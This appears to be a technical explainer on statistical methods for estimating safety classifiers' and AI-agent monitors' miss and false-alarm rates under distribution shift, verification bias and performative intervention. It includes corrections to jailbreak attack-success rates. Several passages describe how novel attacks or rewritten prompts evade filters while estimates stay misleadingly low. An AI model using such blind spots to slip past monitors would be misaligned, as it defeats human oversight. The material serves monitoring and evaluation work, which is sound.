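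Wang and colleagues did not try to weight the images themselves. They adjusted for this single probability, $c$, using weights that also depend on the label:

$$w(y,c) = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid c)}.$$

For example, about 23% of the images show fluid around the lungs. If, based on the patient's history, the chance of fluid was 10% and the fluid was there, the image gets a weight of 2.3. If the chance was 60%, the weight is about 0.4. Unexpected cases count for more, and the history no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data. The calculation assumes that images look the same as before among patients with the same label and the same value of $c$. This condition is coarse, like the one for language.

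As a second test, Wang and colleagues paired each image that showed a finding with an image that had nearly the same $c$ but didn't show the finding. The table shows results for two findings, with sensitivity converted to FNR. The threshold was chosen separately in each setting to keep the FPR at 5%.

| | Original data | Reweighted | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, collapsed lung | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
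| AUROC, fluid around the lungs | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| FNR, fluid around the lungs | 39.2% | 51.2% | 60.7% |

AUROC fell for all 13 findings in both tests. The fall was statistically significant for all 13 after matching, but after reweighting it was significant only for the six findings for which the text model's probabilities were relatively well calibrated. Poorly calibrated probabilities may have weakened the adjustment for the others, much as wrong gender records weakened Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment.

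Reweighting and matching measure different things. Matching kept nearly all the images that showed a finding, so at a fixed threshold the FNR would have hardly changed. But it discarded most of the images without a finding, and those that remained came mainly from patients whose history wrongly suggested disease. Keeping the FPR at 5% on these harder negatives required a stricter threshold, which raised the FNR to 60.7%. An operator who left the threshold unchanged would have seen more false alarms instead.

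The AUROC figures are more trustworthy than the FNRs. For several findings, including a collapsed lung, the reported overall sensitivity is far below the sensitivity in each of the two groups that make up the test set, which is impossible at a single threshold. The figures for fluid around the lungs don't have this problem. The target population is also hypothetical, so the study shows how much a change in patients' histories affects the models' performance, but not whether weighting would have predicted the error rate at a real second hospital.

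### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who has not yet chosen a threshold can use learn-then-test to look for one that keeps an error rate below a limit. For each candidate threshold, the method uses the labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit, and it accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. If the tests are corrected for multiple comparisons, the chance of accepting a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The standard version assumes that the labelled data and the target have the same distribution.

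*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by multiplying each labelled item's loss by its importance weight. The paper tests this on synthetic fraud data, limiting the false positive rate while minimising missed frauds. As in safety classification, the harmful cases in fraud detection are rare and come from people who try to hide them, though synthetic data may not reproduce how they hide them.

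The alternative was rejection sampling, which discards labelled items at random until the rest resemble the target. In the language example, it would keep all 200 non-English items but only one in six English items, leaving 333. Weighting gives an effective sample size of 500. Almeida and colleagues report that weighting was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling and led to lower FNRs overall.

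To guarantee an FNR below a given value, an operator needs the upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, to be below that value. In the language example, the adjusted FNR is 23.75%, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 33%. An operator who had promised an FNR below 25% would therefore have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or label more items in other languages.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee. It limits the error rate on average over repeated samples of labelled data, so the error rate at any single threshold may exceed the limit. The method applies to error rates that only rise or only fall as the threshold rises, such as the FNR. Under covariate shift, it can work with weights that have no upper bound, because the threshold depends on the weight of the item being classified and becomes more conservative for unfamiliar items. For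 a safety classifier with a strict limit on FNR, this would mean flagging any sufficiently unfamiliar item.

These guarantees hold when the weights are known. *Conformal Risk Control* suggests estimating them from unlabelled target data but leaves the consequences of doing so to future research. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which covers a wider class of error measures, requires bounded weights. If a weight model can't distinguish English from Swahili, the procedure will still incorrectly certify a threshold at the stated confidence level.

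The threshold can also change future traffic, because users whose prompts are blocked may rewrite them. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) studies shifts that a decision rule causes in its own data, and includes an experiment on limiting the FNR in breast cancer diagnosis. Its method met the required limits in tests on three datasets. People trying to evade a filter are harder to account for, because their rewritten prompts may be unlike anything in the labelled data, in which case no weight can correct for the difference.

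## What can be estimated when only the share of harmful items changes?

If only the share of harmful items changes, which is called label shift, a classifier's FNR and FPR stay as they were in the source, and an analyst can use them with the target's flag rate to work out the new base rate and precision. The adjustments in the previous section assumed that harm was equally common in source and target at each value of the covariates. Label shift allows the harm rate to change, but requires the distribution of texts to stay the same among harmful items and among harmless items. Whether this is plausible depends partly on whether harm is a cause or an effect of the text, which a later section discusses.

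### Precision at different base rates

As the causal diagram showed earlier, FNR and FPR stay the same when only the share of harmful items changes, because the mix of texts within each class does not change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves this result.

Precision changes with the base rate, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\pi}{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

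For a classifier whose FNR and FPR are both 10%, this gives the following values.

| Base rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 26% | 69.2% |
| 5% | 14% | 32.1% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10.08% | 0.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 items are harmful, and the classifier flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless items, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct.

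### From the flag rate to the base rate

The denominator of that formula is the flag rate, $r$, which an operator can observe without labels. Solving for the base rate gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The earlier calculation that turned a flag rate of 50% into a base rate of 50% used this estimator. With the base rate, the analyst can fill in the whole table of verdicts and labels. For example, misses make up a share $\mathrm{FNR}\times\hat\pi$ of all items.

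The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is the difference between the classifier's flag rates on harmful and harmless items, which is 0.8 in the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires $J$ to differ from zero. If a classifier flags 30% of harmful items and 30% of harmless ones, its overall flag rate is 30% whatever the base rate, so it can't be used to estimate the share of harmful items.

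### Why low base rates are hard to estimate

At a low base rate, most flags are false alarms, and the estimator subtracts the FPR from a flag rate that is nearly the same. A flag rate of 10.8% implies a base rate of 1.0% if the FPR is 10%, 0.4% if it is 10.5%, and a negative number if it is 11%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to LLM judges and give its approximate variance:

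$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\pi^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled target items, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful source items. With 800 harmless and 200 harmful source items and unlimited unlabelled data, a 95% confidence interval for a base rate of 1% runs from 0% to about 3.6%. Narrowing it to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 21,000 labelled harmless items.

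An operator who can get new labels may do better to label a random sample of the target. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, a judge with an FNR and FPR of 10% gives a better estimate than the same number of direct labels only if the base rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a base rate of 1%, the variance of the direct estimate is about one-fourteenth that of the judge-based one. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat direct labelling.

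When the flag rate falls below the FPR, analysts usually report a base rate of zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using GPT-5.4 to find similar pairs among items from different reviewers of scientific papers. Its cut-off is an FPR of 3.2%, estimated from 3 errors in 94 dissimilar pairs. The 95% confidence interval for that FPR runs from about 1% to 9%, so a fair number of pairs could be similar even when the estimate is zero.

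*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a judge in commercial use flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with AI agents. The paper argues that nobody can bound the true failure rate in this case without human labels. This is right if the judge's FNR on the batch is unknown, because the judge may be missing every failure. But if the FNR were known to be 80%, zero flags among 1,000 independent items would put the failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

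### Several kinds of harm

Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's verdicts. With $v$ for the verdict, there is one equation for each possible verdict $i$:

$$P_t(v=i)=\sum_j P_s(v=i\mid y=j)\,P_t(y=j).$$

The analyst measures the left-hand side on unlabelled target data and the first factor on labelled source data, then solves for the class shares. In the following example, a classifier sorts requests into three classes and passes those it labels harmless.

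| True class | Called harmless | Called cyberattack | Called weapons | Source share | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 6% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Cyberattack | 10% | 80% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Weapons | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5% | 15% |

In the target, the classifier labels 75.5% of requests harmless, 10.3% cyberattacks and 14.2% weapons requests. Solving the three equations gives the target shares in the last column. The FNR over all harmful requests rises from 12.5% to 17.5%, because weapons requests are harder to catch and now outnumber cyberattacks. An analyst who used only "flag" and "pass" would estimate a base rate of 18.7% instead of 20% and still put the FNR at 12.5%. Using separate classes therefore keeps the estimates correct when the mix of known harms changes, as long as each kind of harm looks the same as before.

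The equations have a unique solution only if the matrix of verdict rates is invertible, meaning that no class's row in the table is a weighted combination of the others. If the classifier gave weapons requests the same verdict rates as an even mixture of harmless requests and cyberattacks, we could not tell the two apart from the verdicts. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in the target to appear in the source. Their bound on the squared error grows as the matrix gets closer to non-invertible, and it is loose even for a perfect classifier if one class is very rare in the source.

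### Using scores instead of verdicts

Black-box shift estimation in its basic form treats a barely flagged item and an obvious attack alike. Maximum-likelihood label shift estimation uses the classifier's probabilities instead. It looks for the class weights $w_y=P_t(y)/P_s(y)$ that make the unlabelled target data most likely:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w \sum_j \log \sum_y w_y\,P_s(y\mid X_j),\qquad \sum_y w_y P_s(y)=1,\quad w_y\ge 0.$$

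The analyst can find them by alternating between two steps. The first averages the probabilities of harm over the target to estimate the base rate, and the second updates each item's probability to reflect that base rate. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In the earlier example, flagged items had a 69.2% chance of being harmful and passed items a 2.7% chance, and the flag rate rose to 50%. The first average is 36.0%, the same as the estimate under covariate shift. The next three averages are 44.7%, 48.1% and 49.3%, approaching the label-shift estimate of 50%.

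Garg, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the method converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the source data and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. Without calibration, the estimate can be far off. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of each class but always reports 95% confidence, and half the source items are harmful. If the base rate falls to 1%, the method estimates 6.4%. Rogan–Gladen would give 1%, because it uses the measured error rates rather than the reported confidence.

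In experiments on synthetic data and small images, Garg and colleagues found that the maximum-likelihood method, when given well-calibrated scores, had between a tenth and a half of the mean squared error of black-box shift estimation. They attribute the lower error to the finer detail in the scores, since the two methods performed similarly when both used only verdicts.

### A new kind of harm

All of these methods can fail badly when attackers invent a new kind of harmful item. Suppose the base rate is still 20% and the FPR still 10%, but half of the harmful items are now of a new kind, and the classifier catches only 50% of these. It catches 90% of the others, so the true FNR is 30%. The flag rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%, or 22%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the base rate is (22% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 15%, instead of 20%.

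| | True value | Estimate under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 15% |
| FNR | 30% | 10% |
| Precision | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Harmful items passed, per 1,000 | 60 | 15 |

Misses have tripled from 20 to 60, but the operator sees the flag rate fall from 26% to 22% and concludes that harm has become less common and that fewer harmful items are getting through. Checking the flagged items would hardly help, because precision is close to what the method predicts.

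The estimator counts each kind of harmful item according to how often the classifier flags it. The classifier flags 10% of harmless items and 90% of familiar harmful ones. It flags 50% of the new kind, which is halfway between, so the estimator counts each new item as half a harmful item. If the classifier flagged only 10% of the new kind, the estimator would count none of them as harmful. The method is therefore worst at detecting the attacks that most often evade the classifier.

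### Letting more than the base rate change

One repair is to measure the error rates again in the target. Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021) do this in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*. They estimate the error rates from a small labelled sample of the target, and the distribution of verdicts from a large unlabelled one. They developed the method to estimate how common different causes of children's deaths are. A team can include extra harmful items in the labelled sample, because its base rate need not match that of the rest of the target. But within each class, the labelled items must resemble the unlabelled ones.

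In the example above, 100 representative harmful items from the target would give an FNR estimate of about 30%, and the base rate estimate would then be 12%/0.6, or 20%, which is correct. With so few items, the 95% interval for the FNR would be about 22% to 40%. Finding representative harmful items is the difficult part, since a team that looks only among flagged items will find too few of the new kind.

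Another repair allows a few recorded features to change along with the base rate. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* calls this sparse joint shift. If $x_I$ stands for the features that change and $x_{\text{rest}}$ for the others, the assumption is

$$P_t(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y)=P_s(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y).$$

Label shift is the special case in which $x_I$ is empty. Covariate shift is another special case if only a few features drive it.

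Language can be the changing feature. In the previous section's example, the classifier missed 5% of harmful English items and 30% of harmful items in other languages. Suppose its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, and the share of harmful items has fallen in English and risen in the other languages. The analyst can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group separately.

| | English | Other languages | All |
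|---|---|---|---|
| Target items | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 57 | 168 | 225 |
| Harmful (estimated) | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Harmful and passed (estimated) | 1 | 54 | 55 |

The FNR is 55/200, or 27.5%. Standardising by language gave 23.75% because it assumed the harm rate within each group was unchanged. Assuming plain label shift would give the overall source FNR of 13.3%.

The SEES algorithm can be used when the analyst does not know which features changed. It searches for a way to weight the source data so that it resembles the unlabelled target data, using weights that depend on the label and at most a few features. The answer is unique only if the remaining features still distinguish the classes well enough, so the number of changing features must be small. In tests on real datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard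 approaches.

For text, someone would first have to choose a few features, such as language, length and account type. A new style of attack would still violate the assumption unless one of those features captured it.

### Predicting accuracy under prior probability shift

Prior probability shift is another name for label shift. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, use it to predict a classifier's accuracy, F1 or any other measure that depends on the table of verdicts and labels. They treat the cells of the target table as unknowns and write down everything that the cells must satisfy:

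- the cells add up to one
- the flagged cells add up to the observed flag rate
- the error rates within each class equal the source rates
- the harmful cells add up to an estimate of the base rate

With exact data, the simplest version rescales the source table. The source had 20 misses per 1,000 items at a base rate of 20%, so a base rate of 50% implies 50 misses per 1,000. With limited data, the equations are slightly inconsistent, and a version called O-LEAP finds the table that comes closest to satisfying them all. It takes its base rate from a more sophisticated method that uses the distribution of scores from a separate classifier.

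The tests used 29 two-class and 24 many-class datasets. From each dataset, 1,000 target samples of 100 items were drawn, each with a random base rate. O-LEAP predicted accuracy with a lower average error than the other methods, which included ATC and a recalibrated version of CBPE. But when the base rate had barely changed, assuming unchanged accuracy often worked better than any of the methods. O-LEAP's confidence intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

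These results show how well the method works when its assumption holds, because the researchers created every shift by resampling the classes. The datasets were tables of features, and Volpi and colleagues leave deep learning classifiers to future work. LEAP also can't detect a change in the FNR, since it takes the FNR from the source.

### Correcting attack success rates

Jailbreak researchers face the same problem when they correct a judge's results. The judge audit described earlier multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. Precision depends on how often the attack succeeds, so a precision measured on one attack doesn't apply to another, even if the judge's FNR and FPR are identical for both.

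For example, suppose a judge has an FNR and FPR of 10%. Attack A succeeds 50% of the time, and the judge's precision on it is 90%. Attack B succeeds 5% of the time, but the judge counts 14% of attempts as successes. The table shows four ways to correct the 14% figure with labels from attack A.

| Correction for attack B | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Multiply by the precision from A | 12.6% |
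| Use A's probabilities of success for both flagged and passed answers | 21.2% |
| Add the average difference between label and verdict in A | 14% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the FNR and FPR from A | 5% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the calibration and test data had different true rates, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. Multiplying by precision also leaves out the successes that the judge missed. With the correct precision of 32.1%, it would give 4.5% for attack B.

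Rogan–Gladen still requires the judge to have the same FNR and FPR on both attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable systems have measured attack success rates of 60% and 46% because the judge's error rates differ between them. The paper suggests that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may cause the target model to give rambling answers that judges misclassify as compliance.

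A small difference in the judge's error rates between attacks matters more when the judge is poor, because the estimator divides by $J$. If the judge's FPR on attack B were 15% instead of 10%, the estimate for B would be 10.9% instead of 5%. If the judge had an FNR and FPR of 40% on attack A and an FPR of 45% on attack B, the estimate for B would be 28.8%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on real data, where two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Using shared error rates for both models, Rogan–Gladen estimated that the more accurate model was worse by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 points with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected verdicts also ranked the models in the wrong order, but by smaller margins (12.7 and 11.5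 points).

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts on other answers only to refine the estimate, giving the judge little weight if it is unreliable. It identified the better model with both judges, though it put the difference at about 14 points. PPI++ does not assume that error rates carry over from one model to another, but it needs human labels for every model, and comparing attacks would require them for every attack.

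## What if labels exist only for items the classifier flagged?

If reviewers label only the items that a classifier flagged, we can estimate its precision but not its FNR, because nobody has looked for harm among the items it passed. Such labels are common because someone often has to review flagged items anyway, and most passed items are harmless and tedious to read. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen passed items makes the FNR identifiable, but the estimate is usually imprecise.

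### How the verdict decides which items get a label

Verification bias is the error that arises when an item's chance of being labelled depends on the classifier's own verdict. The causal diagram has one more variable than before:

```
    harm label ◄── text ──► verdict ──► labelled or not
```

Calculating error rates from the labelled items alone means conditioning on whether an item was labelled. This does not affect precision, because precision is already conditional on the classifier's verdict, which blocks the path between that variable and the harm label. But flagged items are overrepresented among the labelled ones, so the estimated FNR is too low and the estimated FPR is too high.

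Epidemiologists face this problem when a test's result decides who gets a more invasive examination. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) mentions a prostate cancer study in which doctors recommended a biopsy only after an abnormal blood test or physical examination. Sometimes doctors cannot check negative results at all. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for tumours that have spread. A surgeon can take tissue from a bright spot on the scan, but a clear scan doesn't show where to look.

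Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 items, and reviewers label all 1,000 and find 800 harmful. Its precision is 80%. Any number of the 9,000 passed items could be harmful, so the FNR could be anywhere from 0% to 92%. The FPR can be estimated more precisely if harm is rare. If at most 10% of the passed items are harmful, the FPR is between 2.2% and 2.4%.

### The correction of Begg and Greenes

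Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires labels for some passed items, chosen without regard to whether they are harmful. Suppose reviewers draw 300 of the 9,000 passed items at random and find 6 harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harmful among the labelled | 800 | 6 |
| Harmful among all (estimated) | 800 | 180 |

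Counting only labelled items gives an FNR of 6/806, or 0.7%. But 2% of the sampled passed items are harmful, which implies 180 harmful items among all 9,000. The corrected FNR is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}=\frac{0.02\times 9{,}000}{0.8\times 1{,}000+0.02\times 9{,}000}=\frac{180}{980}=18.4\%.$$

The FPR changes just as much, from 200/494 (40.5%) to 200/9,020 (2.2%). With naive counting, a classifier that misses almost a fifth of harmful items would appear to catch nearly all of them and to wrongly flag about 40% of harmless items.

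The corrected FNR is uncertain because it depends on only six harmful items among the 300 sampled, each of which represents 30 passed items. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of passed items is 0.7% to 4.3%, which gives an FNR of roughly 8% to 33%. Labelling more flagged items would hardly narrow the FNR interval. If the 300 items had included no harmful ones, the estimate would have been 0%, but an FNR of 10% would still have been compatible with the data.

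Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that corrected estimates can be far off in screening, where doctors find few missed cases. They simulated studies of 5,000 patients with 10% verified and a true AUROC of 0.75. The middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They also cite a cervical cancer study of 435 women in which a single missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from the reported 100% to 70%.

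### When labelling depends on other variables

Reviewers may also choose passed items for other reasons, such as user complaints. Suppose users reported 1,000 of the 9,000 passed items, and reviewers label a larger share of those than of the rest.

| Passed items | Number | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Harmful among all (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by users | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
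| Not reported | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 |

In the pooled labels, 21 of 300 passed items (7%) are harmful, which would imply 630 misses and an FNR of 44%. Applying the correction separately to reported and unreported items gives 180 misses and the correct FNR of 18.4%.

With many variables, the analyst can fit a model for $q_i$, the probability that item $i$ gets a label, and weight each labelled item by its inverse:

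$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{labelled}}(1-f(X_i))\,Y_i/\hat q_i}{\sum_{\text{labelled}}Y_i/\hat q_i}=\frac{20\times 5+1\times 80}{800+20\times 5+1\times 80}=\frac{180}{980}.$$

This is the same problem as moving from source to target, with the labelled items as the source and all items as the target, so Alonzo also describes outcome-model and doubly robust estimators. If several filters can each send an item to review, whether it gets labelled depends on all of their results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to this case for three screening tests.

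These corrections all assume that the analyst has recorded every reason for labelling that is related to harm. De Groot and colleagues point out that the analyst cannot test this assumption with the data. In a heart study that Alonzo reanalyses, doctors verified 62.5% of positive results but only 6.9% of negative ones. The correction raises the test's estimated FNR from 25.9% to 76.0%, partly because 15 of the 28 verified negatives had the disease. But doctors who order an invasive examination after a normal result may well have other grounds for suspicion. If so, those 28 patients were more likely to have the disease than the other patients who tested negative, and 76.0% is too high.

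An analyst can at least calculate how much such selection would change the estimated FNR. If reviewers in the first example were twice as likely to pick a harmful passed item as a harmless one, the same 300 labels would imply an FNR of 10.2%. If they were half as likely, the FNR would be 30.6%.

A different error arises when flagged and passed items get their labels from different sources. De Groot and colleagues describe a test for elbow fractures in which patients with positive results were supposed to get an X-ray and most of the others got only a phone call. A safety team might similarly have experts label flagged items and an LLM judge label passed ones. If the judge wrongly calls 2% of harmless items harmful, it will find about 12 harmful items among the 300 passed items instead of 6, and the estimated FNR will be 31%.

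### An audit that labelled only flagged answers

The audit of LLM judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has verification bias by design because its human raters saw only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged using a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditors expected nearly all the other answers to be harmless, especially for the attack that sends up to 10,000 altered copies of each request.

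The labels do give StrongREJECT's precision. Raters found 1,437 of 6,642 flagged answers harmful, so its precision was 21.6% if these answers are representative of all those it flagged. The finding that false alarms inflate attack success rates therefore still holds, at least for this judge. But low precision doesn't imply a high FPR, because the vast majority of attack attempts fail.

The audit cannot measure StrongREJECT's false negative rate. If StrongREJECT did not flag a million answers and one in 1,000 of them was harmful, it missed 1,000 successful attacks, compared with the 1,437 that the raters confirmed. The audit's corrected ranking of attacks does not account for missed successes, so it could be wrong if StrongREJECT misses more of them for some attacks than for others.

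The results for the other four judges, including their AUROCs, apply only to answers that StrongREJECT flagged. Judges tend to wrongly flag the same harmless answers, so the four judges' FPRs on all answers are probably much lower. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 5% of harmless answers, and another judge flags 50% of those and 1% of the rest, that judge's overall FPR is only about 3.5%. The four judges' overall FNRs are probably higher than on the flagged answers, because harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed may be hard for other judges to detect too.

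The audit found some evidence that judges share errors. Three judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. These judges still provide a poor second opinion on flagged answers, but their near-chance accuracy applies only to this unusually hard sample.

### When acting on a flag changes the outcome

In the examples so far, a harmful item remained harmful whether or not anyone labelled it. If the label is a later event, acting on a flag can prevent that event. Suppose that a monitor watches an AI agent and predicts whether its current run will end in damage, such as lost data. An operator may stop the run when the monitor flags it, and the diagram becomes

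```
    agent's run ──► verdict ──► intervention ──► damage
         └─────────────────────────────────────────▲
```

Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it was supposed to predict. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes verification bias as perhaps one of the earliest known forms of this problem.

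Let the potential outcome $Y(0)$ be 1 if damage would occur when the operator leaves the run alone, and let $Y(1)$ be 1 if damage would occur when she stops it. Only one of these outcomes happens for each run. The monitor's counterfactual FNR is $P(f(X)=0\mid Y(0)=1)$, the share of runs it passes among those that would cause damage if left alone.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 900 |
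| Would cause damage if left alone | 80 | 20 |
| Stopped by the operator | 90 | 0 |
| Damage that occurs | 8 | 20 |

The monitor's true FNR is 20/100, or 20%, and its precision is 80%. But the operator sees damage in only 8 of the 100 flagged runs and in 20 of the passed runs, which suggests a precision of 8% and an FNR of 20/28, or 71%. The monitor looks worse when the operator is better at preventing damage. Verification bias has the opposite effect on the FNR, making it look lower than it is.

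Using only the runs that the operator left alone gives the correct precision, since 8 of the 10 untouched flagged runs caused damage, but it does not correct the FNR. Correcting the FNR requires the propensity to intervene, the probability that the operator stops a given run. Each flagged run had a 10% chance of being left alone, so each untouched one counts as ten runs. The 8 untouched flagged runs that caused damage then represent 80, and the FNR is 20/(80+20), or 20%.

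Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give three conditions for this kind of estimate:

- the outcome observed in an untouched case is the one that would have followed from leaving it alone
- among cases with the same recorded variables, intervention is unrelated to what would have happened without it
- every kind of case has some chance of being left alone

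The third condition fails if the operator stops every flagged run. In the example, the FNR could then be anything from 17% to 100%. Operators are more likely to stop every flagged run when the monitor is more accurate, because they have more reason to act on its flags.

Boyer and colleagues applied their estimators to a model that predicts heart disease in people who don't take statins. Some participants started taking statins during the study, which lowered their risk. The ordinary estimate of the model's mean squared error was 0.069, while three adjusted estimates ranged from 0.086 to 0.109. The adjusted estimates differed by more than sampling error would readily explain, and Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one of the models used to compute them was wrong. In a simulation, the ordinary estimate also favoured the worse of two prediction models.

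Propensities are hard to estimate if operators' trust in a monitor changes over time. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tracks precision or calibration among untreated patients, which doesn't require propensities. This works if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded variables. It can also work when doctors use unrecorded information, if the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if precision is always 20 points lower among untreated patients than overall, a drop from 60% to 50% among them means overall precision also fell by 10 points.

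An earlier version of that work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), reports that the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery. A model that the researchers kept retraining remained well calibrated. Neither result gives an FNR, which would still require propensities.

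The 2023 paper compares monitoring methods on simulated hospital readmissions, where a follow-up appointment can prevent a readmission. A monitor that did not account for the effect of appointments raised an alarm fastest when a shift affected all patients, partly because its observed precision had already fallen when doctors began acting on the predictions. It was among the slowest in other settings. Randomising appointments sped up detection only when the shift affected outcomes under the less common treatment. None of these papers tests a safety classifier.

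### Which safety classifiers this affects

Filters that judge text are mostly safe from performativity. Blocking a request for malware doesn't change what the request says, so a reviewer can still label it if the service keeps a copy. However, a filter that cuts off an answer midway hides the part that might have been harmful. And if "harmful" means that the AI system would have complied with a request, blocking the request prevents the answer a reviewer would need to label it. In both cases, the operator can generate the full answer without showing it to the user, and label that.

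Monitors that predict events are much more exposed to this problem. An operator who stops an agent's run or suspends an account can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and it may be unacceptable to let some dangerous runs continue just to find out. The operator could instead replay flagged runs in an isolated copy of the system, or ask experts whether the agent's commands would have caused damage. Expert labels don't require the missing outcome, but they define harm by expert judgment rather than by what happened. The experts should not see the monitor's verdict, because it might sway them.

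Any kind of filter can also change what users write next, which relabelling old items cannot correct.

### Measuring missed harm by probability sampling

A platform can avoid verification bias if it decides in advance how likely each item is to be labelled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy.

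Every item viewed that day has some chance of selection, roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. An LLM then labels the selected items. If item $i$ has $C_i$ views, label $Y_i$ and selection probability $p_i$ on each draw, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

If two items have equal views but one has ten times the risk score, that item is about ten times as likely to enter the sample but is weighted a tenth as much in the estimate. The risk score therefore affects how many violations the sample contains without biasing the estimate. For three policies, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

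In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence when the score got worse at recognising violations, but confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring items received very large weights.

Prevalence among viewed content is close to the share of passed items that are harmful (2% in the first example), although it counts views instead of items. To get a filter's FNR, an operator would also need to count the harmful items the filter blocked before anyone saw them. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, and the study does not report FNRs for its safety models.

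The LLM's labels can still be wrong. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are false positives. Dobi and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction when the LLM's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the LLM's error rates by having people check a random part of the same sample, because the LLM may do worse on risky or popular content than on a convenient test set.

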